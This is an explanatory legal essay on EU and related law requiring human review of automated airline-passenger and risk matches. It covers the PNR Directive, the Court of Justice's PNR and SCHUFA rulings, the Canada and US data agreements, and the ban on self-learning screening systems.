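# Human review of automated passenger and risk matches: legal duties and evidence

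## How automated screening flags a traveller and who checks the result

In human review, an official checks an automated match after a computer flags a traveller and before police or border officers act on it. Governments receive data on too many air passengers for officers to read every record, so software selects a small number for attention. Because it often selects the wrong people, EU law requires a person to review each match.

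The most detailed rules concern airline bookings. When someone books a flight, the airline stores a passenger name record (PNR). *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (2016) of the European Parliament and Council of the European Union, the PNR Directive, requires airlines to send these records to the authorities for every flight between the EU and the rest of the world, and allows the authorities to screen them for signs of terrorism and serious crime. Member states may add flights within the EU. In 2017 the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian campaign group, challenged in court the Belgian law that put the Directive into effect. The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) in Case C-817/19, the PNR judgment, upheld the Directive but interpreted its powers narrowly.

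Other systems also use a computer to flag people and a person to check the result. ETIAS, the EU's planned travel authorisation for visitors who need no visa, will send flagged applications to officials for a manual check. The EU had not set an exact start date when the Swedish outlet Realtid published *Flygresan blir digital, men européerna håller igen* in 2026. In Canada, software uses airline data to flag passengers before they land, and border officers examine those passengers. Police forces that use live face recognition compare faces in a camera feed with a watch list, and an officer looks at each alert before approaching anyone.

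### From the booking to the arrivals hall

When a traveller books a flight from São Paulo to Brussels, her record may hold her name, contact details, itinerary, means of payment, travel agent, seat, baggage and the names of others on the same booking. Annex I of the PNR Directive lists nineteen such categories of data. Airlines collect this data for their own commercial purposes, and the Directive does not require them to collect more or passengers to supply more. Some records contain little beyond a name, a date and a route.

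Between 48 and 24 hours before departure, the airline sends the passenger name record (PNR) to the Passenger Information Unit, the national office that runs the screening and reviews the results. The airline sends the record again, or only the changes, once nobody can board or leave the aircraft. The first transfer gives reviewers a day or more to check a flag. If the detail that triggers the flag first appears in the second transfer, they have roughly the length of the flight.

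Each unit is, or forms part of, an authority responsible for fighting terrorism or serious crime, and police or customs may lend it staff, so the official who reviews a flagged booking may be a police officer on secondment. However, no other public authority has direct access to the stored records, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), which reviewed the Directive's first two years in operation. Police who want information about a passenger's booking have to get it from the unit.

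In paragraph 177 of the PNR judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union divided the unit's work on an incoming flight into two stages. First, a computer compares each record with databases or with pre-determined criteria, which are rules for flagging travellers. The Court called a positive result a "hit". Then a member of the unit's staff examines the hit "by non-automated means" to verify whether the police or another authority needs to act under national law. The Court used "match" only for a hit confirmed by this examination.

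Official documents use "hit" and "match" inconsistently. The Court calls the computer's result a "hit" and a result upheld by a reviewer a "match". Article 6(5) of the Directive uses "positive match" for the computer's output, and in 2020 Commission staff called automated results "matches" and those confirmed on review "hits". Clearer labels are *automated match* for a traveller flagged by the computer before any human check, *confirmed match* for an automated match that a reviewer has upheld, and *individual review* for the check in between.

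The São Paulo passenger's record will most likely produce no automated match. In 2019, according to the Commission, the computers flagged 0.59% of the passengers whose data the units had collected. A reviewer checks any match. If the reviewer discards it, nothing goes to the police, and the unit may store the negative result so that the same error does not recur on her next trip. If the reviewer confirms it, the unit sends her data, or the result of the analysis, to a competent authority, meaning the police or another body that may act on a reviewed match. The unit must send these case by case, so it cannot forward a day's list of flagged names.

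Under Article 6(2), screening is meant to find people who "require further examination" because they *may* be involved in a terrorist offence or serious crime. A reviewer who confirms a match therefore makes no finding of guilt, and the competent authority still has to decide whether to meet the aircraft, search a suitcase, watch the traveller or do nothing. Article 7(6) also bars the authority from taking any decision that seriously affects a person only because of the automated processing. On paper, then, two sets of officials must consider a match before anyone acts on it.

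Almost every state has named its police as a competent authority, most have also named customs, and many have named intelligence services. The European Commission reported that these authorities generally cooperate well with the units, but that in some states they still give little feedback on the outcome of the cases they receive. The reasons include confidentiality, data protection and the length of investigations. A reviewer in such a state may confirm matches for years without learning which were correct.

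The Court held that automated analysis of unverified data necessarily has a margin of error. By its reading of the Commission's figures, at least five in six automated matches in 2018 and 2019 proved wrong on review. It concluded at paragraph 124 that the suitability of the whole system for fighting terrorism and serious crime "essentially depends" on the human check working properly. On that reasoning, a state whose reviewers approve every automated match has lost much of its justification for screening passengers.

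### Two kinds of match, and how each goes wrong

A database match occurs when the booking corresponds to an entry on a list of wanted persons or objects. Units compare records with national police files and, in most states, with the Schengen Information System, the shared European database of alerts on people and objects that authorities are looking for. Many also use Interpol's register of stolen and lost travel documents. In one successful case that national authorities reported to the Commission, a man sentenced to six years in prison for drug offences was on the run. His booking matched an alert at least a day before his flight from outside the EU, and police arrested him as soon as he landed.

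That result depended on the passenger being the man on the list. Bookings are weak evidence of identity, because passengers or their agents type in the details and the airline has no duty under the Directive to verify them. Names are sometimes misspelt or have "Mr" fused to the surname, and some bookings have an email address in the payment field. The most damaging gap is the date of birth, which many bookings lack. Without it, a reviewer may be unable to tell a passenger with a common name from a fugitive with the same name. One state told the European Commission that it had to discard a large majority of its matches because it lacked the details needed to confirm them.

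A database match can also identify the right person for a reason unrelated to terrorism or serious crime, because the Schengen system covers a wider range of alerts than the PNR Directive does. An alert does not always show the offence behind it, so a reviewer may confirm the passenger's identity before finding that the match falls outside the Directive. Some states avoid this problem by searching only selected categories of alert. Others search them all and leave the reviewer to remove matches that fall outside the Directive, which takes time and, as Commission staff acknowledged, is hard to reconcile with the Directive's strict limits on purpose.

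Better identity data should reduce same-name errors. Advance passenger information, which airlines usually take from the passport at check-in, includes the date of birth, but airlines have not collected this information on all flights. Two EU regulations adopted in December 2024 widen its collection. Airlines will have to send it through a central router to the Passenger Information Units for all flights to and from the EU and for selected flights within the EU. The European Commission's *Passenger name record (PNR)* overview describes this as work for "the next years", so reviewers will deal with incomplete bookings for some time.

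A rule match occurs when a booking fits pre-determined criteria, rather than a name on a list. Analysts draw these criteria from past investigations and intelligence. The Commission's staff gave the example of a passenger who flies a route that drug traffickers often use, bought the ticket at the last moment and paid in cash. National authorities also reported indicators such as a travel agency known to serve traffickers, a route longer and more expensive than a tourist or business traveller would choose, and luggage that does not fit the length of the stay. This method can find people unknown to the police. In one reported case, the criteria suggested that a passenger might be on the way to a terrorist training camp. The passenger's travel history showed repeated trips to the same place with the final destination concealed, and investigators later confirmed that the passenger belonged to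 a violent extremist organisation.

A rule match usually has the right passenger and accurate booking details, such as a cash payment the day before departure. But these details describe lawful behaviour that has ordinary explanations. People buy late tickets because a parent has died, pay cash because they have no bank card, and take unusual routes because a relative found them a cheap fare. Correcting the spelling of a name or adding a date of birth would not remove such a match, since every fact in it may already be correct.

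When an offence is rare, even a rule that is good by most standards can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose that 100 out of a million passengers are carrying drugs, and that a rule flags 60 of them and one in every 200 of the others. It will flag about 5,000 innocent people, so only about one in 84 of the matches a reviewer opens will be for a courier. A stricter rule would flag fewer innocent people but would usually miss more of the couriers.

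For a database match, the reviewer therefore mostly has to establish whether the traveller is the person listed, and another document or a birth date may settle that. For a rule match, the reviewer has to judge whether a combination of lawful behaviour gives reason to suspect this particular person, and no single piece of data is likely to settle the matter. Rule matches leave much more room for the reviewer's own assumptions about who looks like an offender.

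### What a match can cost the traveller

For most travellers whom officers stop, the consequence is questioning or a search. Belgium's figures for 2025 give some idea of the proportions. Its unit analysed nearly 39.62 million travel movements and sent 4,087 alerts to other authorities, as The Brussels Times reported in *Belgium made 80 arrests last year by analysing passenger data* (2026). The total included international buses from the middle of the year. Of the alerts, 313 ended in an arrest, questioning or detention. Customs officers made 1,177 inspections based on the unit's data, and 526 produced results, including part of a haul of more than two tonnes of drugs. The other 651 evidently found nothing. The totals do not separate database matches from rule matches. An inspection that finds nothing does not prove that the suspicion was unreasonable, but someone still went through a search.

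Officers may also arrest a traveller, and border guards may refuse entry to a foreign visitor whom they consider a threat. The Directive does not allow screening to undermine the right of EU citizens and their families to enter a member state. Once data become part of a police case, national law determines how long the police keep them, which may be long after the traveller has left the airport.

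A reviewer's decision to confirm a match may also determine whether the authorities keep a person's travel history for years. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022) explains that states may not keep every passenger's data for the full five years that the Directive provides for. After six months, they need objective evidence of a risk, such as a verified positive match, to keep a passenger's data.

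Four rights in the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union are at issue, including the rights to private and family life (Article 7) and the protection of personal data (Article 8). Screening interferes with both of these for every passenger, flagged or not, because bookings taken together can reveal travel habits, relationships, finances and even health. At paragraph 96, the Court of Justice of the European Union repeated that the interference exists whether or not the person has suffered any inconvenience. An automated match increases the interference because an official then studies the record closely, even if they discard the match a minute later. Accurate review limits the harm of a bad match but does not undo it, which is a reason to have fewer bad matches as well as better reviewers.

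Article 21 prohibits discrimination, and the Court treated indirect discrimination as unlawful too. A rule that never mentions religion or ethnic origin can still discriminate indirectly if it mainly affects one group, for instance through the routes it selects. The reviewer is supposed to catch such effects but may add to them by confirming matches more readily for some passengers than for others.

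Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy before a court, but a passenger whose suitcase officers have opened may not know whether a shared name, a cash payment or a random check led them to her. She cannot sensibly decide whether to sue without some understanding of how the screening works. The Court therefore required the competent authority to make sure that she can understand how the criteria and the software operate, although the authority need not show her the criteria themselves at that stage.

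## When the law accepts that a human made the decision

The PNR Directive has separate rules for the two human checks on an airline booking. Articles 6(5) and 6(6) require the Passenger Information Unit to review each automated match before it sends a passenger's details to the police. Article 7(6) forbids the police, customs and other competent authorities from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a passenger, or significantly affects her, based only on automated processing of her booking.

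The unit must review every match, whether it would lead to an arrest or to two questions at the baggage belt. The ban on the police and customs in Article 7(6) covers only decisions with serious effects, and the line is not always clear. Guidelines on automated decisions from the Article 29 Working Party, in which the EU's national data protection authorities met until 2018, give refusal of entry to a country as an example of a legal effect. For other effects, the test is whether the decision could seriously alter someone's circumstances or choices, last a long time, or exclude or discriminate against the person. An arrest plainly qualifies, but a ten-minute search that finds nothing may not. If the Directive had contained only Article 7(6), authorities could have argued that minor checks needed no human review.

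Whether the police comply with Article 7(6) also depends on the quality of the unit's review. An officer who acts on a confirmed match normally has more than the computer's output, because a reviewer has examined the booking and found a reason for suspicion. If the reviewer approved the match without reading it, the officer has only the computer's output and the reviewer's sign-off, and a decision to detain the passenger on that basis looks very much like the kind that Article 7(6) forbids. The PNR judgment also requires the police to give the reviewer's result priority over the computer's when the two differ.

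### Which rule binds which authority

The same booking falls under different laws as it moves from the airline to the arrivals hall. The airline collects it under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data. In the PNR judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR does not govern a Passenger Information Unit or the police when they process bookings solely under the PNR Directive. It does govern authorities that use passenger data for border control under the EU's older rules on advance passenger information. The general law for police work is Directive (EU) 2016/680, the Law Enforcement Directive. It also covers tools that use no passenger data, such as face recognition or programs that score suspects.

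Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect her. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions, whether or not the effect is adverse. A border guard who refuses entry on immigration grounds normally acts under the GDPR. So will the national officials who assess ETIAS applications, unless they are working to prevent or investigate terrorism and serious crime. The Law Enforcement Directive applies to that work.

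Both laws allow exceptions that Articles 6 and 7 of the PNR Directive do not. Under Article 11, a national parliament may authorise a police computer to decide alone if the law contains safeguards, including at least a right to obtain human intervention. Article 22 allows similar legislation and also makes exceptions for consent and for contracts. Recital 20 of the PNR Directive, which the Court quoted, bases the ban on the rights to data protection and non-discrimination. A state therefore could not pass a law letting its software send matches straight to the police, although Article 11 might allow this for another kind of police data.

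The United Kingdom has moved further from a general prohibition. Under its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers may make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The definition applies to companies and public bodies, including the police.

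Earlier British law, like Article 11, prohibited solely automated police decisions with serious effects unless a law authorised them. The 2025 Act generally allows them, with tighter conditions where they rely on sensitive data such as ethnic origin or biometric identification. After any such decision, the police must inform the person and let her make representations, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. They may withhold these safeguards where necessary, for example to protect an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. A British force could therefore act on some computer outputs before an officer reviews them, whereas the PNR Directive requires the review to come first.

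### How much involvement is enough

None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review or a minimum share of matches that reviewers must reject. Under the Working Party's guidelines, which its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing a human step. If an employee routinely applies the computer's profiles to people without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. The person who oversees the decision must have the authority and competence to change it and must consider all the relevant data.

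The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, took a similar position in its guidance on AI and data protection, written before the 2025 Act. It expects reviewers to weigh and interpret the computer's recommendation, look at the available input data and consider other factors. They must also be able to go against the recommendation. By using the word "meaningful", the new Act therefore puts a familiar standard into statute, although courts have yet to show how strictly they will apply it to the police.

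Under the guidelines, several arrangements that look adequate on a Passenger Information Unit's organisation chart would fall short. A junior officer who needs a superior's permission to discard a match, but not to confirm one, has limited authority to change the outcome. A reviewer who sees only a name and the words "high risk" lacks the relevant data. Reviewers' competence is harder to judge where the police give them little feedback. The EU's AI Act adds separate duties on human oversight for high-risk systems.

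On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected the ride-hailing company Uber's claim that people, rather than software, had decided to close several drivers' accounts. Uber's systems had pointed to fraud, and the company argued that specialists on its risk team had investigated by hand. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that its employees' part in the decisions was much more than purely symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge those employees had.

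In the Ola case, the court also applied Article 22 to scores, even without a dismissal. Ola's software assigned drivers a fraud probability score and an earnings profile, which it used in allocating work, and the court ordered the company to give drivers information about both.

Both rulings concern private companies under the GDPR, so they do not bind a police unit, but their approach to proof would still be useful there. An authority that relies on human involvement usually holds all the evidence of it, such as who looked at a match, what they saw and how often they disagreed. If a court accepted the existence of a review team as sufficient proof, as the lower Dutch court came close to doing, a passenger could hardly ever show that nobody had considered her case.

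Discards are the most obvious evidence that reviewers influence outcomes. The Court relied on the rejection of at least five in six automated matches, which is hard to reconcile with routine approval. But a pooled figure can hide differences between types of match. Suppose a unit receives 1,000 database matches and discards 900 because the passenger merely shares a name with a wanted person. It also receives 100 rule matches and confirms 98. Its overall discard rate is 82%, yet its reviewers have approved almost every rule match, and these are the matches that most need human review.

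### SCHUFA and the automated match

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the result to banks and other businesses. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. The company told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision about her, since it only supplied information and the lender chose what to do with it.

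On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice rejected that argument. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the business that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice considered the word "decision" broad enough to include a calculation with that effect.

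The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the automated processing behind it. The bank would have that duty but would generally lack the information to fulfil it. An organisation could also avoid Article 22 by having one body calculate the score and another sign the decision.

A police unit's automated match is much like such a score. The Law Enforcement Directive uses nearly the same words as the GDPR for decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling". Its definition of profiling includes predictions about a person's behaviour or movements, so it covers a rule match. Work on a match is also split between several bodies. One team may write the pre-determined criteria, another may review the results, and a police or customs officer elsewhere may stop the passenger. That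 officer often cannot explain why the computer selected the passenger, just as the bank could not explain the score.

If reviewers confirm nearly every match of a certain type and officers search nearly everyone whose details they receive, a match leads to a search about as reliably as the low credit score led to the loan refusal in SCHUFA. On that case's reasoning, a court would then have good grounds to treat the match itself as the decision. The reviewers and officers would not change that, just as the bank's loan officers did not.

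There are strong reasons not to treat every match this way. SCHUFA interpreted the GDPR, which does not apply to a unit's screening under the PNR Directive. More importantly, the credit agency sent out its score without anyone reviewing it, but a unit may pass on an automated match only after a person has upheld it. If reviewers discard five out of six matches, the police do not draw strongly on the computer's output, because most of it never reaches them. A discarded match also has little further effect on the passenger, although an official has read her record and the unit may store the result.

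A successful SCHUFA argument might change less than its supporters hope. If an automated match were a decision under Article 11, national law could still authorise it with suitable safeguards. The PNR Directive authorises the screening and requires individual review, the most important safeguard. A unit with careful reviewers would therefore probably comply either way. If reviewers approved every match, the unit would already breach Article 6(5), and a passenger who could prove this could challenge it without relying on SCHUFA.

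The ruling matters more to police systems that have no equivalent of Article 6(5). A force may buy a program that scores people for their likelihood of offending and describe the score as advice because an officer always takes the final decision. Article 11 alone would govern that program. SCHUFA answers the claim that advice cannot be a decision, and its reasoning should apply to the extent that officers follow the score, which can be measured by how often they depart from it. The reasoning should apply to a Passenger Information Unit only where the figures for a particular type of match show that review has become a formality.

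### Canada, Iceland and Switzerland

Before the PNR Directive took full effect, the Court had already insisted on human review of passenger matches. In 2014 the EU and Canada signed an agreement that would have let Canada receive booking data from European airlines, and the European Parliament asked the Court whether the agreement was compatible with EU law. Article 15 barred Canada from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that significantly and adversely affected a passenger.

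In Opinion 1/15, of 26 July 2017, the Court found that the EU could not conclude the agreement as it stood, for reasons that went well beyond Article 15. Its reasoning on automated screening started from the margin of error in analysing unverified bookings, a point it repeated in the PNR judgment. At paragraph 173 it concluded that a person must re-examine each positive result individually, by non-automated means, before the authorities take a measure that adversely affects the passenger. Such a measure could not rest "solely and decisively" on the automated result. By including "decisively", the Court came close to the idea it would use in SCHUFA six years later, that the weight given to the computer's output matters as well as whether a person was involved.

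Opinion 1/15 requires re-examination before an adverse measure, whereas Article 6(6) of the PNR Directive requires review before the data reach the police. In Canada, the border agency runs the screening and also employs the officers who meet the passenger, so there is no transfer from a separate unit to the police before which a review could take place. It is therefore hard to say whether an interview at the border is the re-examination or already the adverse measure. If it were the re-examination, the passenger would have to undergo questioning to find out whether the automated match was correct. The safer reading is that an officer should look at the booking before anyone stops the passenger.

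The Commission asked for permission to negotiate a replacement in October 2017 and presented the finished text in March 2024, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion* (2025). Parliament consented on 12 March 2025 by 521 votes to 90, with 45 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *EU/Canada Agreement* (2025). Parliament's summary describes the new agreement as ensuring full respect for the Charter as the Court has interpreted it.

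The new *Agreement between Canada and the European Union* still covers "Automated processing of PNR data" in Article 15. For the EU's institutions, Opinion 1/15 sets the minimum that this article must guarantee, because they had no power to conclude an agreement that fell below it. The Court's opinions do not bind Canadian officers, who owe passengers what the agreement and Canadian law provide. If Canada and the EU disagreed about how thorough a re-examination must be, the EU could cite paragraph 173 of the opinion but would have to use the agreement's own procedures for disputes and suspension.

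Agreements with Iceland and Switzerland entered into force on 1 December 2026. The Brussels Times reported that the EU signed the Icelandic agreement in October 2025 and the Swiss one in March 2026, and that the Commission described both as including data protection safeguards. The article gives no further detail on human review, so it does not establish that either agreement has a clause equivalent to Article 6(5). The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the signing* (2025) gives the Swiss agreement the same purposes as the PNR Directive, which are to prevent, detect, investigate and prosecute terrorist offences and serious crime.

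The duty seems to exist in some form in both Iceland and Switzerland, for two reasons. Opinion 1/15 applies to any agreement under which the EU sends bookings to a non-member state for automated screening, so the EU could not lawfully have left out a human check before adverse measures. As members of the Schengen area, both countries also had to adopt the Law Enforcement Directive's rules, including Article 11. Neither reason guarantees the earlier check that the PNR Directive requires, before a match goes to the police. A passenger or her lawyer would need an express clause in the agreement or in national law to rely on that check.

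### Human intervention on request

An agreement with the United States would test the difference between review before action and review on request. Since 2022 the US has required countries in its Visa Waiver Program, whose citizens may visit for up to 90 days without a visa, to join an Enhanced Border Security Partnership. Under these partnerships, US border officials could search other countries' databases for information about travellers, and those countries could search American ones. The European Commission has negotiated a framework under which EU members would then make their own agreements on which databases to open.

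The Council of the European Union's *Framework Agreement between the European Union and the United States of America* (2026) contains the draft of 16 April, which the campaign group Statewatch published on 1 May. Under the draft, a US official who had reason to believe that a traveller posed a genuine risk to public security or public order could send an automated query to a European country with which the traveller had some connection, using personal details or fingerprints. The system would confirm any match in near real time and, where available, send identifying data and a photograph.

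The European authority would then "immediately assess" whether the match related to a risk, taking account of factors such as convictions, terrorist threats and immigration violations. It would send the resulting indication of risk in near real time for a traveller at the border. Article 9(4) would require a human assessment only when the US asked for further information, and the person making it would check whether the request met the conditions for the exchange. Article 9(4) does not require that person to decide whether the traveller is the person in the database or whether she is dangerous.

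Article 21 of the draft bars "significant adverse actions" based solely on automated processing without human involvement, unless each side's law authorises them with safeguards that include "the possibility to obtain human intervention". The wording closely follows the 2016 EU–US agreement on data protection in police cooperation and resembles Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive. It is weaker than the 2012 EU–US agreement on passenger name records, in which the US promised not to take significant adverse decisions based solely on automated processing, with no such exception.

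A traveller can use a right to request a human only if she knows that a computer made the decision and finds out in time, which is difficult if her travel authorisation fails the day before her flight. Article 25 of the draft would let the authorities inform people through general published notices, subject to exceptions for security and investigations. Lund and Berthélémy (2026), in a legal analysis for the campaign network European Digital Rights, argue that travellers usually would not know that a decision about them had been automated and so could not ask for human intervention. Under individual review, a person checks the match even if the traveller never learns of it.

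Lund and Berthélémy also object that near-real-time answers leave little room for human intervention and strongly encourage automation. That seems right for queries from a border desk, where an official would have to consult a foreign conviction record while the traveller waited. The objection is weaker for visas and travel authorisations, where the draft asks for the indication of risk "without delay" and a European authority could choose to staff the review.

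A query under the draft could start with the same kind of rule match for which EU law demands individual review, although supporters could distinguish the EU–US exchange from the PNR screening in Opinion 1/15. PNR screening covers every passenger on a flight, including people against whom the authorities have nothing, and uses unverified bookings. The exchange would begin with a reason to suspect one person and would search official records. But the draft accepts "risk assessments and scenarios", trend analysis and "patterns identified" as possible reasons. According to Lund and Berthélémy, the US already profiles all its visitors in its Automated Targeting System, which combines police and border records, airline bookings, data from commercial brokers and social media.

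The arrangement would also be closer to SCHUFA than PNR screening is. A European authority would produce an indication of risk, and a US official who could not see the reasoning behind it would decide whether to admit the traveller. If officials refused almost everyone with an adverse indication, the European authority could struggle to claim that it had only supplied information. Its own processing would still be subject to whichever of Article 11 or Article 22 applied, even though US officials refused entry under American law. The comparison with SCHUFA is weaker if the authority only confirms that someone appears in a database, because that confirmation contains no assessment of the person.

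The April text has since been revised. The Council of the European Union's *Third revised draft Framework Agreement* (2026) dates from 7 July, and on 10 September the Commission proposed that the EU sign and conclude the agreement. Cuomo (2026), in *EU–US*, reported that the proposed text requires a risk to be "serious and genuine", rather than only "genuine" as in the April draft, and requires a review at least once a year of how long the authorities keep data. Her account does not cover automated decisions, so the April wording of Article 21 indicates the negotiators' approach, but the final clause may differ.

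The European Parliament's briefing *Enhanced Border Security Partnership* (28 September 2026) stated that the framework still needed the approval of Parliament and the Council. The German outlet Netzpolitik reported in *Auch der EU-Datenschützer rügt geplantes Polizeiabkommen mit den USA* (2026) that the two sides plan to apply the agreement provisionally as soon as they sign it, with Parliament's consent to follow. Washington's deadline for the partnerships is 31 December 2026. Travellers could therefore become subject to the exchange before Parliament votes on its safeguards.

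The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), Wojciech Wiewiórowski, advises the EU institutions on data protection. In the first of his two opinions, dated 17 September 2025, he supported a common framework but asked that each query be specifically justified and that member states be legally able to refuse in individual cases (Riehle, 2026, *EU Council Moves Ahead on Data Sharing for US Border Purposes*). In its release, the EDPS (2025) called border security a legitimate aim but stressed that the exchange would seriously interfere with fundamental rights.

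Wiewiórowski's second opinion, published on 27 October 2026, addressed the text for signature. According to Netzpolitik, he warned that searches prompted by trend analysis could turn into dragnets based on patterns of behaviour, leading to profiling and unjustified unequal treatment. He wanted the requesting authority at least to state what its suspicion concerned. He also insisted that the presence of someone's data in a European police file must not by itself justify further measures, because these files often include witnesses and victims. A computer can quickly find a woman's name in a file, but unless the entry clearly records her role, someone has to read it to learn that she is there because, for example, she reported a burglary.

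Member states could still add that step. The April draft limits information sharing to what their bilateral agreements allow, and a requested authority may refuse to answer if doing so would conflict with its domestic law. A government could require an official to read the record behind each match before sending any indication of risk. For travellers at a border desk, it would have to reconcile that check with its promise to answer in near real time.

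## Writing the criteria that reviewers apply

Article 6(5) of the PNR Directive requires a person to review each automated match and verify whether the authorities need to act, but it sets no test for that review. Without one, two equally careful officials could reach opposite conclusions about the same booking. In the PNR judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this by imposing one duty on the state and another on the Passenger Information Unit.

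Under paragraph 205, member states must lay down "clear and precise rules" to guide and support the reviewers' analysis. The rules must protect private life, personal data and equality, and in particular ensure that the unit follows a uniform practice that respects the ban on discrimination. Under paragraph 206, states must also ensure that the unit sets objective review criteria for upholding or discarding a match. These criteria must allow the reviewer to verify whether, and to what extent, the match concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and to verify that the screening did not discriminate. The Court required these criteria because of the "fairly substantial" number of wrong matches.

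Paragraph 205 requires uniformity only within each unit. Two units might review a passenger who flies to Brussels via Madrid, and the paragraph does not prevent one from discarding a match that the other confirms.

The Court did not define "objective". The European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) offers some help on a related question, whether an offence is sufficiently linked to air travel. The Board wants facts and evidence of such a link and considers a police officer's purely subjective expectation insufficient. By the same standard, a reviewer should not confirm a match because "something about this booking feels wrong", but 60 kilos of luggage for a three-day stay could be a valid reason.

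### The computer's criteria and the reviewer's

Review criteria are easy to confuse with the pre-determined criteria that the computer applies. Article 6(4) of the Directive requires pre-determined criteria to be targeted, proportionate and specific. The Court of Justice of the European Union read these requirements together and concluded, at paragraph 198, that the criteria must target people whom the authorities might reasonably suspect of terrorism or serious crime. Under paragraph 199, units may base the criteria on how people prepare for and make a journey, if the authorities' experience links that conduct to crime. Buying a ticket late and in cash for a trafficking route is an example of such conduct. The Directive forbids criteria based on religion or ethnic origin.

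Pre-determined criteria must also take account of both incriminating and exonerating circumstances (paragraph 200). The Court gave no example, but an exception in the rule would be one way to comply. A rule for drug couriers might flag late cash purchases on a certain route unless the passenger is flying home on a return ticket bought months earlier.

Wanted lists must meet similar standards. The Court read Article 6(3) as allowing comparison only with databases of people or objects that the authorities are seeking or have under alert. It rejected a wider reading that would have let units mine other files, including those of intelligence agencies, for profiles of travellers.

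Reviewers need different criteria from the computer's. A reviewer who asks only whether the booking fits the rule will confirm every rule match whose data are correct, because the computer has already established the fit. Her criteria must direct her to something the computer did not consider, such as the rest of the booking or the reliability of the details that triggered the match. Both sets of criteria can refer to suspicion without duplicating each other. A rule selects people who might be suspects, and most of them will not be. The reviewer then decides whether the facts about one passenger support a reasonable suspicion, the threshold that the Court set for sending a match to the police.

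The two sets of criteria should still influence each other. Paragraph 201 requires units to revise their pre-determined criteria regularly, using their experience to reduce false positives as much as possible. Much of that experience consists of reviewers' reasons for discarding matches. Suppose a rule produces 200 automated matches in three months. Reviewers confirm 50 and discard 150, including 90 in which the passenger was travelling with children for a long stay. Analysts then add that circumstance to the rule as an exception. With the same traffic, the rule now produces 110 matches, and reviewers again confirm 50.

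The discard rate in this example falls from 75% to about 55%, although the reviewers are no more lenient and 90 families have avoided an official's attention. A falling discard rate can therefore mean that the unit has improved its rules, but it can also mean that reviewers have stopped thinking, so the figure needs a record of rule changes beside it.

Police do not normally examine people whose matches a reviewer discards, so the unit does not know whether any of the 90 was a courier. Once the exception is in the software, no reviewer will see passengers who fit it. Units that turn discards into exceptions without first testing some of the discarded matches risk making a reviewer's mistake permanent.

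### Why the Court excluded self-learning systems

At paragraph 194, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the word "pre-determined" rules out artificial intelligence in self-learning systems, which it equated with "machine learning". It described these systems as able to change the assessment process, including the criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review. The Court was following its Advocate General, the adviser who gives an independent opinion before the judges decide.

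Another reason, given in paragraph 195, is that such technology is opaque, so it may be impossible to find out why a program flagged someone. If the São Paulo passenger appears on a reviewer's screen with a score of 0.91 and no explanation, the reviewer can check that the name and flight are correct, but she cannot ask whether the suspicious fact has an innocent explanation because she does not know which fact it was.

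The reviewer could ignore the score and judge the booking afresh, using the computer only to find records worth reading. That would be a real review of the passenger, but only half of what paragraph 206 requires. She must also verify that the screening did not discriminate, which she cannot do without knowing what it relied on. The passenger has the same difficulty in court, and the Court added that such systems may deprive people of an effective remedy for this reason.

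The French text of paragraph 195 warns that the technology could deprive individual review of its *effet utile*, or practical effect, so that review would still take place but achieve nothing. The case was in French, and the Belgian Constitutional Court (2023) reproduced the French text in its own judgment. The English version refers instead to technology that would make individual review "redundant", which could suggest that the machine would be good enough to make review unnecessary.

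The Court did not expressly address models that developers train by machine learning and then keep unchanged during use. A unit could train a model on past cases, test it, and apply the same weights to every passenger until officials approved a replacement. Whether the ban in paragraph 194 covers such a model depends on how one reads the Court's description of self-learning systems. If the description limits the ban, the ban covers only systems that can alter themselves without human control, not fixed models. If it only explains what the Court took all machine learning to be, the ban covers fixed models too. In English, the comma before the description favours the second reading, but that is weak support for so broad a ban.

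According to the Belgian Constitutional Court's own summary, its *Judgment 131/2023* bars the Belgian unit from using artificial intelligence in self-learning systems that can change the assessment process without human intervention or review. The judgment repeats the Court of Justice's formula and leaves the same question open.

The reasoning in paragraph 195 is a better guide than the punctuation. A large neural network is as opaque when it is fixed as when it keeps changing. Even if paragraph 194 permits a fixed network, reviewers could not apply paragraph 206 to its output, so the unit would still breach the judgment. Software that estimates which factors mattered most would help only if the estimate were faithful to the model. Otherwise, the reviewer would be checking an explanation that sounds plausible but does not reflect how the model produced the match.

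If machine learning produced a fixed model simple enough to read, such as a scorecard with two points for paying in cash and three for a certain route, a reviewer could see exactly why it flagged someone. The scorecard would still have to meet the conditions for pre-determined criteria, including that it take exonerating facts into account and that investigators can explain the connection between the conduct and the crime. Paragraph 180 also forbids methods that the Directive does not expressly mention, so the unit would have to show that a learned scorecard is a set of criteria and not a third technique.

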